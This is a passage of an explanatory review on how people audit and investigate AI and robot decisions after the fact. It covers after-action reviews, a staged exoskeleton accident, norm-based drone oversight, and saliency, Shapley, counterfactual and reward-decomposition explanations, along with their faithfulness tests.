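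Some of the students' conclusions were wrong, or at least unsupported. Several students were sure they had identified the agent's long-term plan, but the diagram could not have shown one because the agent searched only two rounds ahead. One student felt "certain" that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's lower base, and another saw a plan going back to the start of the game.

*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) added a second study, in which 22 students each saw one of two versions of the diagram. The fuller version included the predicted future states, while the other showed only the current state, the possible purchases and a score for each. Both came from the same agent, so any difference in the reviews came from the display or the students. Students who saw the fuller diagram made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, compared with 20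 from the others.

The two groups also reported different kinds of fault. Students with the less detailed diagram complained about strategy, for example that the agent had not spent all its money. Students with the more detailed one made similar complaints, but they also caught false predictions, such as troops that never appeared. Reviewers can check a prediction against what happened next, but if they see only a score, they can only agree or disagree with it.

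The diagram also misled some students by leaving out options. It showed few or none of the purchases that would use up all the agent's money, so these students thought the agent had neglected such purchases. The agent had scored them but ranked them too low to appear. Reviewers could expand the diagram to show more options, but of the 21 whose screen recordings survived, 10 only moved around it and zoomed. Whoever chooses a review tool's opening view therefore has a lot of influence over what reviewers notice.

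Neither study included reviewers who worked without AAR/AI. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. They randomly assigned 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI to review two of the agent's decisions with or without the procedure. Everyone saw the same diagrams, which contained ten known faults. One diagram predicted two new immortals, a type of troop, although the player had only one building that could produce them, at a rate of one per round. Another showed a better than 99% chance of winning after buying one marine, but a 0.1% chance after buying two.

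| Average per reviewer | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten known faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Known faults found per 100 reports | 18 | 12 |

Reviewers using AAR/AI did better on every fault than those without it, and the share of faults they found was about three times as high. Khanna and colleagues write that these reviewers were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability. Reviewers using AAR/AI still missed more than three quarters of the faults, although the researchers had enlarged some of them because people in trial runs rarely noticed the originals.

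The low yield per report is partly due to the scoring, which counted several reports of the same fault only once and excluded complaints about anything outside the list of ten. But an engineer who received these reports would still have had to sort through many that were no use.

The experiment cannot show which part of AAR/AI helped. Its users had to explain each decision and suggest changes, could label the problems they found, and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. The comparison group answered fewer questions and moved around freely. AAR/AI users also spent longer on the task, which may explain some of their success. The people who scored best tended to use labels about counting, the rules of the game or the agent's predictions, which hints at what helped. One wrote that the marines should total nine but the diagram showed six. These reviewers seem to have checked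 the explanation for errors, which requires knowledge of the game but not of neural networks.

Reviewers could audit the log from the Tempe crash in a similar way, since anyone who knows how people cross roads could have seen that the predicted paths were wrong. A reviewer of an end-to-end driving network could still use AAR/AI's questions about what happened, but might have much less to check when asking why.

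### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

Unlike game reviewers, who have a perfect replay, accident investigators usually have to combine a partial record with accounts from witnesses who disagree. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, staged an accident to study how such an investigation works. It was one of a series of mock robot accidents in which volunteers play the victims and witnesses. Other volunteers arrive afterwards to investigate, knowing only what type of robot was involved.

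The robot in this case was an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer's arms lift heavy things. "Paul", a warehouse worker wearing it, argued with his colleague "Mike", who fell and hurt his back. Paul ignored advice to take a break and went on shelving boxes without a supervisor. A box then fell on his face, and a colleague found him unconscious. The organisers had secretly decided that the cause was a power failure.

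Two investigators, one of them a professor with experience in the field, inspected the scene and interviewed everyone involved, including a paramedic and the manufacturer's representative. They then examined the exoskeleton's ethical black box, which had stored data once a second. The readings from the sensors on Paul's muscles were accidentally missing.

| Question | What witnesses said | What the recorder showed | Conclusion |
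|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, and Paul denied it | No movement of the exoskeleton's arms, but no muscle data | Perhaps not, with low confidence |
| Why did the box fall on Paul? | Paul said the exoskeleton stopped responding, while his manager thought he was upset and had made a wrong movement | Every reading dropped to zero | The exoskeleton lost power, with high confidence |

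The record favoured Paul in the argument but did not settle it. The investigators lacked the muscle data, which might have shown whether he had tensed his arms to push. The recorder also measured only the elbows, so it could have missed a shove with the shoulder.

The investigators reached the right answer about the falling box, and the record was decisive in choosing between Paul's account and his manager's. Winfield and colleagues call the row of zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power failure. Yet they recommend that the recorder store a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that the robot is on and working, because zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. The witnesses' accounts help to rule that out, because a broken recorder would not have caused what they described. Paul said he could not raise his hands to protect his face, and the paramedic could not move Paul's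 arm because the frame had gone stiff.

Interviews also revealed causes that no sensor had measured. Paul had broken a safety rule by working alone, and his manager had advised him to stop but had not ordered him to. The investigators recommended making such instructions compulsory, keeping other workers at a safe distance, and adding a fail-safe for power cuts and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

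Neither investigator was an expert on exoskeletons. They found the muscle and control data hard to understand and wanted a tool that could plot or replay it. They also thought they should have looked at the data before the interviews, so that they could ask better questions. But they saw a risk in doing so, because a log can be persuasive while showing only part of what happened. An investigator who had seen no arm movement in the data might have stopped listening to Mike.

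The exercise covered a single case, investigated in one day. It involved a power cut, which is much easier to recognise in a log than a bad decision by a neural network. The exercise supports combining witness accounts with recorder data, but offers little guidance on what to do when a robot had power, worked as built and still did the wrong thing.

### Replay and chat tools

Replay tools like those the investigators wanted already exist. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents one for people who work with an AI agent in the video game Minecraft. In the paper's example, a person and an agent have 15 minutes to build a house together. Afterwards, the person can replay the game from both points of view at once, using a timeline that marks the agent's decision points, and type questions to GPT-4, a language model.

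GPT-4 receives a description of the mission and the agents, a log of events, and the time at which the reviewer paused the video, but not the video itself. If the agent keeps chopping wood after its partner has enough for the whole house, the reviewer can pause there and ask which stage of its program the agent was in. One of the two agents supplied with the tool follows a decision tree, a set of explicit rules, and the log records which rule applied. For that agent, GPT-4 can look up the answer and the reviewer can check it.

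The second agent uses a language model to turn a player's requests into actions, and its log contains the conversation and the commands. If a reviewer asked why this agent had chosen a strange command, GPT-4 could only generate a reason that fitted the log. That answer would appear in the same chat window as an answer about the decision tree and sound just as confident, but only the answer about the decision tree would be based on a recorded cause.

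Gu and colleagues described a user study of the tool but had not run it. The replay with coloured overlays that Dallas and colleagues built, which they call a virtual spectator interface, has been tested in an experiment. Participants reviewed the overlays, a plain recording or a spoken description, and in every case an experimenter told them what they should have done in four situations from their first mission. Their average performance score rose from 8.7 on the first mission to 10.4 on the second.

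The study does not establish whether the format of a review makes a difference. Performance improved by an average of 24% with the overlays, 16% with the recording and 20% with the spoken description, and individual results varied widely within each group. If the groups were equal in size, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the overlays and the recording runs from about 5 percentage points in favour of the recording to about 21 in favour of the overlays. For the overlays and the spoken description, it runs from about 19 points in favour of the description to 27 in favour of the overlays. These results are consistent with either a useful advantage for the overlays or no advantage.

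The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the review from that of practice. Every group improved, but Dallas and colleagues had no group that skipped the review, and they acknowledge that people may simply have got used to the simulator. Some benefit from the review is plausible, since Dodge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate effect from after-action reviews of human performance.

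Participants' understanding of the situation improved by 19% with the overlays and 20% with the spoken description, so the evidence favoring the overlays comes from the 28 people who started with below-average understanding. Among them, the overlay group improved most, but the difference between formats could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). None of these measures shows whether reviewers correctly worked out why a vehicle acted as it did.

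### Checking conduct against stated norms

Some reviews can assess a system without looking inside it. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes checking what goes into the network and what comes out. Before using the system, its owners turn each value they care about into more specific norms, and then into testable requirements. They check whether the system met those requirements while it runs or afterwards.

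Aler Tubella and colleagues give the example of a program that decides on mortgages. To protect privacy, the bank might decide that the program may use only personal data that the tax agency already has. An auditor can check this from the program's inputs. Fairness is harder to check, because people disagree about its meaning. If the rule is that the bank must grant every loan below a certain limit, an auditor needs only one applicant's file. Checking that similar applicants get the same answer requires data on many people and a definition of "similar". Aler Tubella and colleagues also point out that a bank can train a network to usually follow past decisions, yet find it difficult to verify that the network never strays too far from them.

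Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021), in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, apply the method to an unarmed military surveillance drone, although the oversight framework behind their work covers autonomous weapons. The drone flies without contact with its operator, so all checks take place before take-off or after landing. Planners confirm they have a map and suitable weather. They also set three norms, based on existing practice in the Dutch Ministry of Defence: the drone must stay inside its area of operations, keep out of restricted zones and avoid places where an enemy could jam its electronics. An officer has to approve the mission before anyone assigns a drone to it.

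After the flight, people compare the actual path with the plan and with each norm, and record any violation in a debriefing report. Those responsible can then be questioned about it, and the findings are used in setting the norms for the next flight. These steps require no technical knowledge of the drone's software. Verdiesen and colleagues, who modelled the procedure on a computer, call their version a toy example. Experts had yet to evaluate it, and the researchers left vaguer norms such as privacy for later.

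This kind of check could settle several questions about the munition that struck the tractor. Suppose the army had required it to stay within a ten-kilometre stretch of road, to fly only in weather in which the maker had tested it, to have an officer's approval for the search area, and to attack only rocket launchers. An investigator could establish whether the munition left its area, whether the operator launched it in fog and whether the officer had signed. The wreckage of the tractor would prove that the munition had broken the last norm. The army could discipline an operator who had skipped the approval, and compensate the families, without anyone examining the inside of the network.

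The check would not reveal whether the pipes or the low sun had caused the error, so the army would not know what to fix. But if everyone had followed the procedures and seven people still died, the norms were probably inadequate. Perhaps someone should have banned flights over farmland during the harvest. The method also depends on a record that survives the mission. A surveillance drone returns with a record of its flight path, but a loitering munition destroys itself in the strike, so it would have to transmit its position beforehand.

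### Hindsight and fluent explanations

Stating norms in advance also helps because reviewers who know how an operation ended may judge it unfairly. They may think the outcome was more predictable than it really was, a tendency psychologists have called hindsight bias since Baruch Fischhoff's experiments in the 1970s. This bias matters a great deal in law, where a commander's responsibility often depends on what he could have foreseen. The warning signs in the test reports will seem obvious to an investigator who already knows that the target was a tractor.

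One of the AAR/AI studies created good conditions for this bias, although none was designed to measure it. Khanna and colleagues told all participants before the replay that the agent would lose and that their task was to find problems. Most of the resulting reports did not lead to a new known fault. Some participants may have seen mistakes everywhere because they expected a defeat. Both groups had the same instructions, so comparing them cannot show how much the warning mattered.

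AAR/AI has a partial safeguard, because reviewers say what should happen before they see what the agent did. They cannot later claim, or believe, that they had expected something else. An accident investigator could do something similar by showing a few colleagues the record up to just before the harm, without telling them what followed, and asking what they would expect. If they see nothing alarming either, it would be harsh to blame the operator for missing the danger.

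A clear explanation can also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate, a risk the National Academies committee saw too. The students who felt certain of a plan that the diagram could not have shown are a small example. Experience may offer some protection. In Mai and colleagues' study, students who knew strategy games well were more inclined to reject the agent's estimates, while one with less experience thought the agent had chosen certain moves because they had "greater scores".

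Language models could make the problem worse because they write fluently. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a language model's explanations of a robot's behaviour to rule-based ones. They also cite a study by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues in which a model's explanations of a robot's behaviour, based on its log files, were clear but not consistently accurate. These findings suggest that a reviewer's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is accurate, although neither study directly measured whether people became more confident in wrong answers.

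Gu and colleagues plan to secretly add random faults to the Minecraft agent's perception, its choice of actions or its execution of them, and see whether people can work out why it misbehaved. Some participants would use the replay and chat tool and others would not. Because the researchers would know the true cause each time, they could mark every answer right or wrong. If they also asked people how sure they were, they could see whether the tool made reviewers better at finding the cause or only more confident in their answers.

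## Explaining a single decision of a neural network

A language model that writes a reason from a log can only suggest why an agent acted. An analyst who has the network's exact inputs and weights can get stronger evidence by running altered inputs through the same network and measuring how the output changes. Several methods for explaining a single decision after the fact work this way. Their explanations are based on measurements of the network under review but may still be unfaithful to it, and some popular methods have done badly in researchers' tests.

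| Method | What the analyst needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The network and the input it received | A heat map of the parts of the input that affected the output |
| Shapley values | The same, plus typical inputs to stand in for missing information | A number for each feature of the input |
| Counterfactual input | The same, and usually a second network that generates realistic images | A similar input that would have led to a different action |
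| Reward decomposition | A system trained with a separate score for each goal | The advantages and drawbacks of each possible action |
| Policy summary | Recordings of many runs, usually with the network's scores | A few short clips of important moments |

### Saliency maps

Suppose the munition that struck the tractor had transmitted its last camera image, and the army still had a copy of the network. The analyst would want to know whether the irrigation pipes or the low sun caused the mistake.

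One option is to blur part of the image and see what happens. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this for agents that play Atari video games. They blurred a small area around one point, ran the network again, and measured how far its scores for the possible actions moved. If I is the original image, I′ the image with a blur at position (i, j), and u the list of scores, the saliency of that position is

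S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²,

which is half the sum of the squared changes in all the scores. They repeated this every five pixels and coloured the image according to the results.

The maps changed how Greydanus and colleagues understood an agent that played Pong, a simple tennis game, and beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. From watching it play, they had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But while the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Because the movements of the ball and the opponent were fully predictable, the researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this one opponent. A reviewer would want to know this because it suggests the agent would do badly against other opponents.

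For the tractor, a bright patch over the pipes would mean that blurring them changed the scores a lot. It wouldn't show whether the network had responded to the shape of the pipes or to the sunlight on them, because both are in the same pixels. Covering part of an image with a grey square instead of blurring it adds edges and a colour that were not there before, and Greydanus and colleagues warn that this might make a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. They chose blurring to reduce this problem, but a network trained on sharp photographs may still react oddly to a blurred area, which can make the result misleading.

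### Shapley values

A heat map made by blurring one patch at a time can also misrepresent causes that work together. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly, take combinations into account. Let F be a set of n features, and let v(C) be the network's output when it has only the features in the set C. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

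where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of features in C. In words, the features arrive one at a time in random order, and a feature's value is the average change in the output when it arrives. The values add up to the difference between the output with all the features and the output with none.

Here is an invented calculation for the tractor, with two features and two possible networks. The munition attacks if the score for "launcher" is above 0.50.

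| Features present | Score from network 1 | Score from network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pipes only | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Low sun only | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In network 1, the pipes raise the score by 0.20 if they are added first and by 0.70 if they are added second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The low sun raises the score by 0.10 or 0.60, so its Shapley value is 0.35. Network 2 has the same Shapley values, but the army would need to treat it differently. If the army flew only at midday, network 1's score would fall to 0.30 and the tractor would be safe. Network 2's score would fall only to 0.55, and the munition would still attack.

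*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a set of methods for estimating these values for any model. Estimates are necessary because an exact calculation covers every combination of features, and 20 features have more than a million combinations. Shapley values are the only additive explanations that satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This is a large part of their appeal, but meeting the conditions does not guarantee an answer to the army's question about midday flights.

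The analyst must also decide what the network would do without a feature, even though some features, such as the light level in a camera image, are never absent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses the example of a self-driving vehicle that reaches a junction where a sign gives the direction and distance to its destination. The vehicle turns right. If it would have turned at random without the direction, whether or not it had the distance, the direction gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and the distance gets 0. If either one alone would have been enough to make it turn right, each gets 0.25. The vehicle turns right in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from the log of the turn which explanation is right.

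Their general solution is to average the policy's actions over the situations it normally meets that share the known features. When features tend to occur together, this can give credit to a feature the network ignores. For example, if launchers in the army's data usually stand on roads, the road may get credit for a decision it didn't affect. The alternative is to fill in the missing features independently of the known ones. A feature the network ignores then gets zero credit, but the calculation includes impossible scenes, such as midday shadows under a setting sun.

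Beechey and colleagues also distinguish explaining an action from explaining its outcome. In their example, the left and right turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign affects which way the vehicle goes but not how far it travels. Reviewers need this distinction after an accident. Glare on the windscreen might fully explain why a car swerved left but not why a cyclist was injured, if the car would have hit the cyclist anyway.

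### Counterfactual inputs

An analyst can ask the army's question directly by looking for a changed image that would have prevented the attack. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) defines a counterfactual state as one that differs minimally from the original but leads the policy to choose another action. If s is the original situation and a′ the other action, the task is to find

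the s′ closest to s for which π(s′) = a′.

A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have changed the network's decision. The smallest such change is often useless as an explanation, because people can change a network's output by adding noise that no human would notice. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) therefore used a generative network to produce images that resemble real game screens. For a Space Invaders agent, the method might produce a similar screen on which the agent would have fired. The paper reported that such images were useful to people with no expertise in machine learning who had to identify a flawed agent. As of 2022, according to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, few methods could generate counterfactuals for agents trained by reward.

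For the tractor, the generator might produce the same field without the pipes, and the score might fall below 0.50. That would be good evidence about the pipes if nothing else in the picture had changed, but a generator can also soften the shadows or darken the tractor, and the analyst may not notice. Several counterfactuals may also be correct. In network 1, either removing the pipes or raising the sun would have prevented the attack, so an analyst who stops at the first counterfactual will miss the other. A changed image also tests only one decision, whereas a changed detail early in a mission may alter everything that follows.

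### Reward decomposition for a delivery drone

The methods so far trace a decision to the input. Reward decomposition traces it to the goals that developers trained the system to pursue. In reinforcement learning, a network learns from numerical rewards, and many such systems estimate a Q-value for each action. This is the total future reward the system can expect if it takes that action now and follows its usual policy afterwards. Developers can split the reward into named parts, such as delivery and safety. The Q-value then splits in the same way:

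Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a).

A hypothetical delivery drone has to choose between two routes. Route A is short and passes over a market. Route B goes around the market.

| Part of the score | Route A | Route B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Risk to people | −3 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Battery | −2 | −5 | +3 |
| Total | 3 | 1.5 | +1.5 |

The drone flies over the market because route A's total is higher by 1 − 2.5 + 3 = 1.5. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the last column a reward difference explanation. A more compact version, the minimal sufficient explanation, keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the drawbacks. Here that set contains only the battery advantage, whose 3 points exceed the 2.5 points of added risk. The reviewer learns that saving battery outweighed the added risk to people. A heat map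 might have highlighted the market, but it would not have shown that the market counted against route A or that a fuller battery made up for it.

The operator can also use these figures to look for a remedy. Multiplying the risk scores by w would give route A a total of 6 − 3w and route B a total of 2 − 0.5w. The two are equal at w = 1.6, so doubling the weight on risk would send the drone around the market. This is only a first estimate, because a drone retrained with the new weight might behave differently later in the flight, which would change all the scores.

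*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes reward decomposition as appealing because it avoids some of the concerns about methods that rationalise behaviour afterwards. If the drone chooses the route with the highest total, the parts in the table are the quantities that determined its choice. But developers have to split the reward before the system starts learning, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. An investigator can't add the split after a crash without training a different network. A driving network that learned by imitating human drivers may have no reward to split.

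The scores are also predictions, and the table does not show where they came from. Route A's −3 for risk might be a fair estimate for a crowded market, or it might be far too mild because the camera missed half the crowd. The operator would need to change the weights in the first case and the perception system in the second. Septon, Amitai and Amir point out that the scores for a rejected action also do not show what the agent would have done after taking it. Their method, Contrastive Highlights, adds a visual comparison of the agent's behaviour after each action.

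### Summaries of a policy

All of these methods assume that the reviewer knows which decision to examine. A drone may make thousands in one flight, most of them trivial. Policy summaries select a few moments for people to watch. A common measure of a moment's importance is the gap between the best and worst available actions,

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

When the drone is over open fields, every heading might lead to about the same total, so the gap would be close to zero. Near a power line, one heading could destroy the drone, so the gap would be large. The summary shows the moments with the largest gaps, and some versions also leave out moments that look too similar.

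This measure relies on the network's own estimates, so a danger the network missed will look unimportant, which is a problem when reviewing an accident. If a network had misclassified the woman in Tempe as a stationary object outside its lane, its scores for braking and driving on might have been nearly equal, and the summary could have left out the most important seconds.

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) presents a different method, which does not need access to the agent's scores. For each candidate summary, the method trains a simple program to imitate the agent from the clips in that summary alone, then keeps the summary whose imitator best predicts what the agent does elsewhere. The method was tested on a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated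 or only slowed down. The 160 participants watched five clips and then chose, from pairs of new scenes, the one in which they would take over from the car. People who had seen a summary that scored high under this method did better than people who had seen a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

The researchers had planted the fault, so they could mark answers right or wrong, which few studies of explanations for driving do. However, only five questions per person counted, and a fault confined to one lane is easier to notice than most. In a pilot study, participants who saw a collision in the clips tended to match the agent with other clips with collisions, regardless of the agent's speed or lane changes. Accident reviewers could easily do the same, because they most want to see the clip of the crash.

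### How researchers test for faithfulness

Researchers seldom know for certain which factors produced a decision, so they usually test whether an explanation has the properties that any faithful explanation should have.

An explanation of a network's decision should depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrawing the saliency maps each time. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM showed no change, even after the networks had lost everything they had learned. Two related methods passed the test: plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM, which does something similar for a late layer of the network.

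The failed maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using the classifier. An investigator would probably find such a map convincing because it would trace the tractor and its pipes neatly, but it would trace them just as neatly for a network that had learned nothing. With a third method, Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. People judging by eye could have missed that the map's division into evidence for and against "bird" had become meaningless.

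*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound the results of the weight-randomisation test, and describes modified tasks on which guided and plain backpropagation do equally well. A method that fails the original test may therefore be better than it looks. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is reliable, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong things. Developers now use the test on their own designs. For example, the maps of HiT, an image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights.

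A more demanding test starts with a fully hidden game screen and uncovers it a little at a time, beginning with the pixels that a saliency map rated most important. If the map is faithful, the network's preference for its original action should return quickly. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) used this test to compare five ways of making maps, with random maps as a baseline, on 1,000 screens from each of four games.

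The results depended heavily on what replaced the hidden pixels. SARFA, a method designed to find what favoured the chosen action over the others, scored 1.7 on Pac-Man when black replaced them, while random maps scored 0.06. When random colours replaced them, SARFA scored −0.74 and random maps −0.22. This version of SARFA had also used black to make its maps. A version that used noise scored 1.12 on the random colours, but only about as well as random maps on black. In two of the games, random maps beat every standard method on one of the four measures. An analyst who reports that a map "passed a faithfulness test" should therefore say which test, because another might have given the opposite result.

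Huber and colleagues also ran the randomisation test and found that most of the methods depended on the weights. The main exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, which depended little on the output layer, where the network makes its final choice. The method adds up changes in the scores of all actions, including those the agent never came close to taking. Counting only changes in the chosen action's score largely fixed the problem.

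### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

People still have to interpret a saliency map, even a faithful one, and researchers have often not checked their interpretations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about the behaviour of game-playing agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only 3 of the claims had further experimental support. Some would have been impossible to test, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

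In Atrey and colleagues' best example, a saliency map correctly showed which pixels mattered in one frame, but people drew the wrong explanation from it. The example comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good agents often cut a tunnel through the wall and send the ball above it, where it scores quickly. Saliency maps light up around the tunnel, which seems to suggest that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues used a version of the game that let them move the bricks. When they reflected the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side, the bright patch did not move with it. Reflecting the ball and paddle as well did not restore the bright patch around the tunnel.

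They recommend writing the claim down so that an experiment could refute it, and then changing the scene itself. One such claim about the tractor is that the network mistakes long tubes for launch rails. To test it, the army could photograph the same tractor at the same hour with the pipes, without them, and with hay bales in their place. This would cost little, and the photographs would have no smudged pixels that could affect the result.

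In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) ask developers to state how reliable a system's explanations are and to justify that claim. They have more confidence in explanations that come directly from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of the factors it considered. If a separate model generates the explanations, they want people to test them by varying the stated reason and confirming that the behaviour changes. Gagvani and colleagues did something similar with their driving network when they edited a traffic light in the image and checked which internal features responded. Most of the newer research on explaining vehicles' decisions still relies on simulators, recorded video or small worked examples. In a real car, the network's steering also changes the input it receives a moment later, and an edited still image leaves that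 out.

### Two theorems about attribution

If a method's output does not answer the reviewer's question, better tests will not make the method useful. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the credit it gives to all the features adds up to the difference between the network's output on the input being explained and its output on a baseline, such as a black image. A method is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature gets the same credit as it would alone.

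An input can have the same attribution in two networks that respond differently to a small change in it. Suppose a braking network's only input is the car's speed, and its braking score is 0 at the baseline, when the car is stationary, and 0.6 at 20 mph. By completeness, speed's attribution is 0.6, whatever the scores in between. In one such network, the score might rise steadily, so a slightly faster car would brake harder. In another, it might peak at 0.9 at 15 mph and be falling by 20 mph, so a slightly faster car would brake less. A reviewer who reads 0.6 as "more speed means more braking" would be wrong about the second network.

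The theorem makes this general. Suppose a reviewer uses the credit to decide between two descriptions of how the network behaves near the actual input. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first. For any complete and linear method, the worst case over all the networks the reviewer has to consider satisfies

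specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so these methods are not guaranteed to do better than chance. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further from it, and ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. The proof does not cover plain gradients, which are reliable for very small changes to the input.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on trained networks, using eight standard datasets. They checked whether the methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in nearly all the experiments. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed at about chance.

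They propose querying the network many times near the input in question. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the reviewer wants to know whether a 5% change in ten pixels could move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By the same formula, testing a single pixel would take only five queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody can test a whole image this way. But a reviewer who already suspects the pipes has only a short list of features to test, and 20,000 runs of a saved network may take only minutes, which is a strong practical reason to preserve the weights.

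In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. They checked the proof in the programming language Lean. In their lending example, income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated. A model trained from one random starting point may rely mostly on income, while an equally accurate model trained from another relies on the debt-to-income ratio. The top-ranked feature can therefore change on retraining, and they found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

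The theorem is about a feature's importance to a model overall, so it does not rule out a correct explanation of one decision by one network. But that explanation may not apply to the network's replacement. If tubes and shiny metal usually appear together in photographs of launchers, the network that struck the tractor may have relied on the tubes, and its replacement may rely on the shine. A rule against flying near irrigation pipes would then not prevent the replacement's mistakes. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging feature importance over at least 25 retrained models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied. The average describes what such networks tend to learn, so it is useful for choosing training data. An investigator who needs to know why this munition dived has to examine the network it carried.

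### Building models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, whose husky example Wood borrowed, argued in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and instead use interpretable models, whose workings people can follow directly. If an explanation matched the original model in every case, the original would be unnecessary. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

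Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three or four rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well. A defendant can check such a list and challenge it, for example by showing that the court has the wrong number of offences. Heat maps and Shapley values don't allow this, because the defendant would still have to take the explanation on trust.

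The usual reply is that this works for some problems but not others. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and that even experts struggle to interpret them. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as a criminal record. A camera image contains only pixel values, and nobody has written a short list of rules that finds pedestrians in them as well as a neural network does. Researchers, including Rudin's group, have built partly interpretable image classifiers, some of which compare parts of a picture with learned examples. But a person who sees which examples such a classifier matched may still not know why it scored them as similar.

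An interpretable system that performs worse may make accidents easier to investigate but cause more deaths. How much that matters depends partly on how quickly each system improves. Suppose an opaque network fails to detect 100 pedestrians a year across a fleet of cars, and an interpretable one fails to detect 200 in its first year. If engineers can find and fix half the interpretable system's faults each year, it misses 200, 100, 50 and 25 pedestrians over four years, a total of 375, while the opaque network misses 400. These numbers are invented, and they assume that nobody can improve the opaque network, which is too pessimistic because engineers can often reduce errors by retraining on the cases that went wrong, without knowing why they went wrong. Rudin's case is therefore strongest where an interpretable model performs about as well, or where retraining keeps failing to remove a fault.

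Developers can use different approaches for different parts of a system. The drone could use an opaque network to find people in its camera image and a short, readable formula to weigh risk against battery. Uber's car in Tempe had a similar division, which is why investigators could see that its classification of the woman kept changing. The log did not show why it changed. To find that out, someone would have had to test the classifier itself.

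## Reading the transcripts of language-model agents

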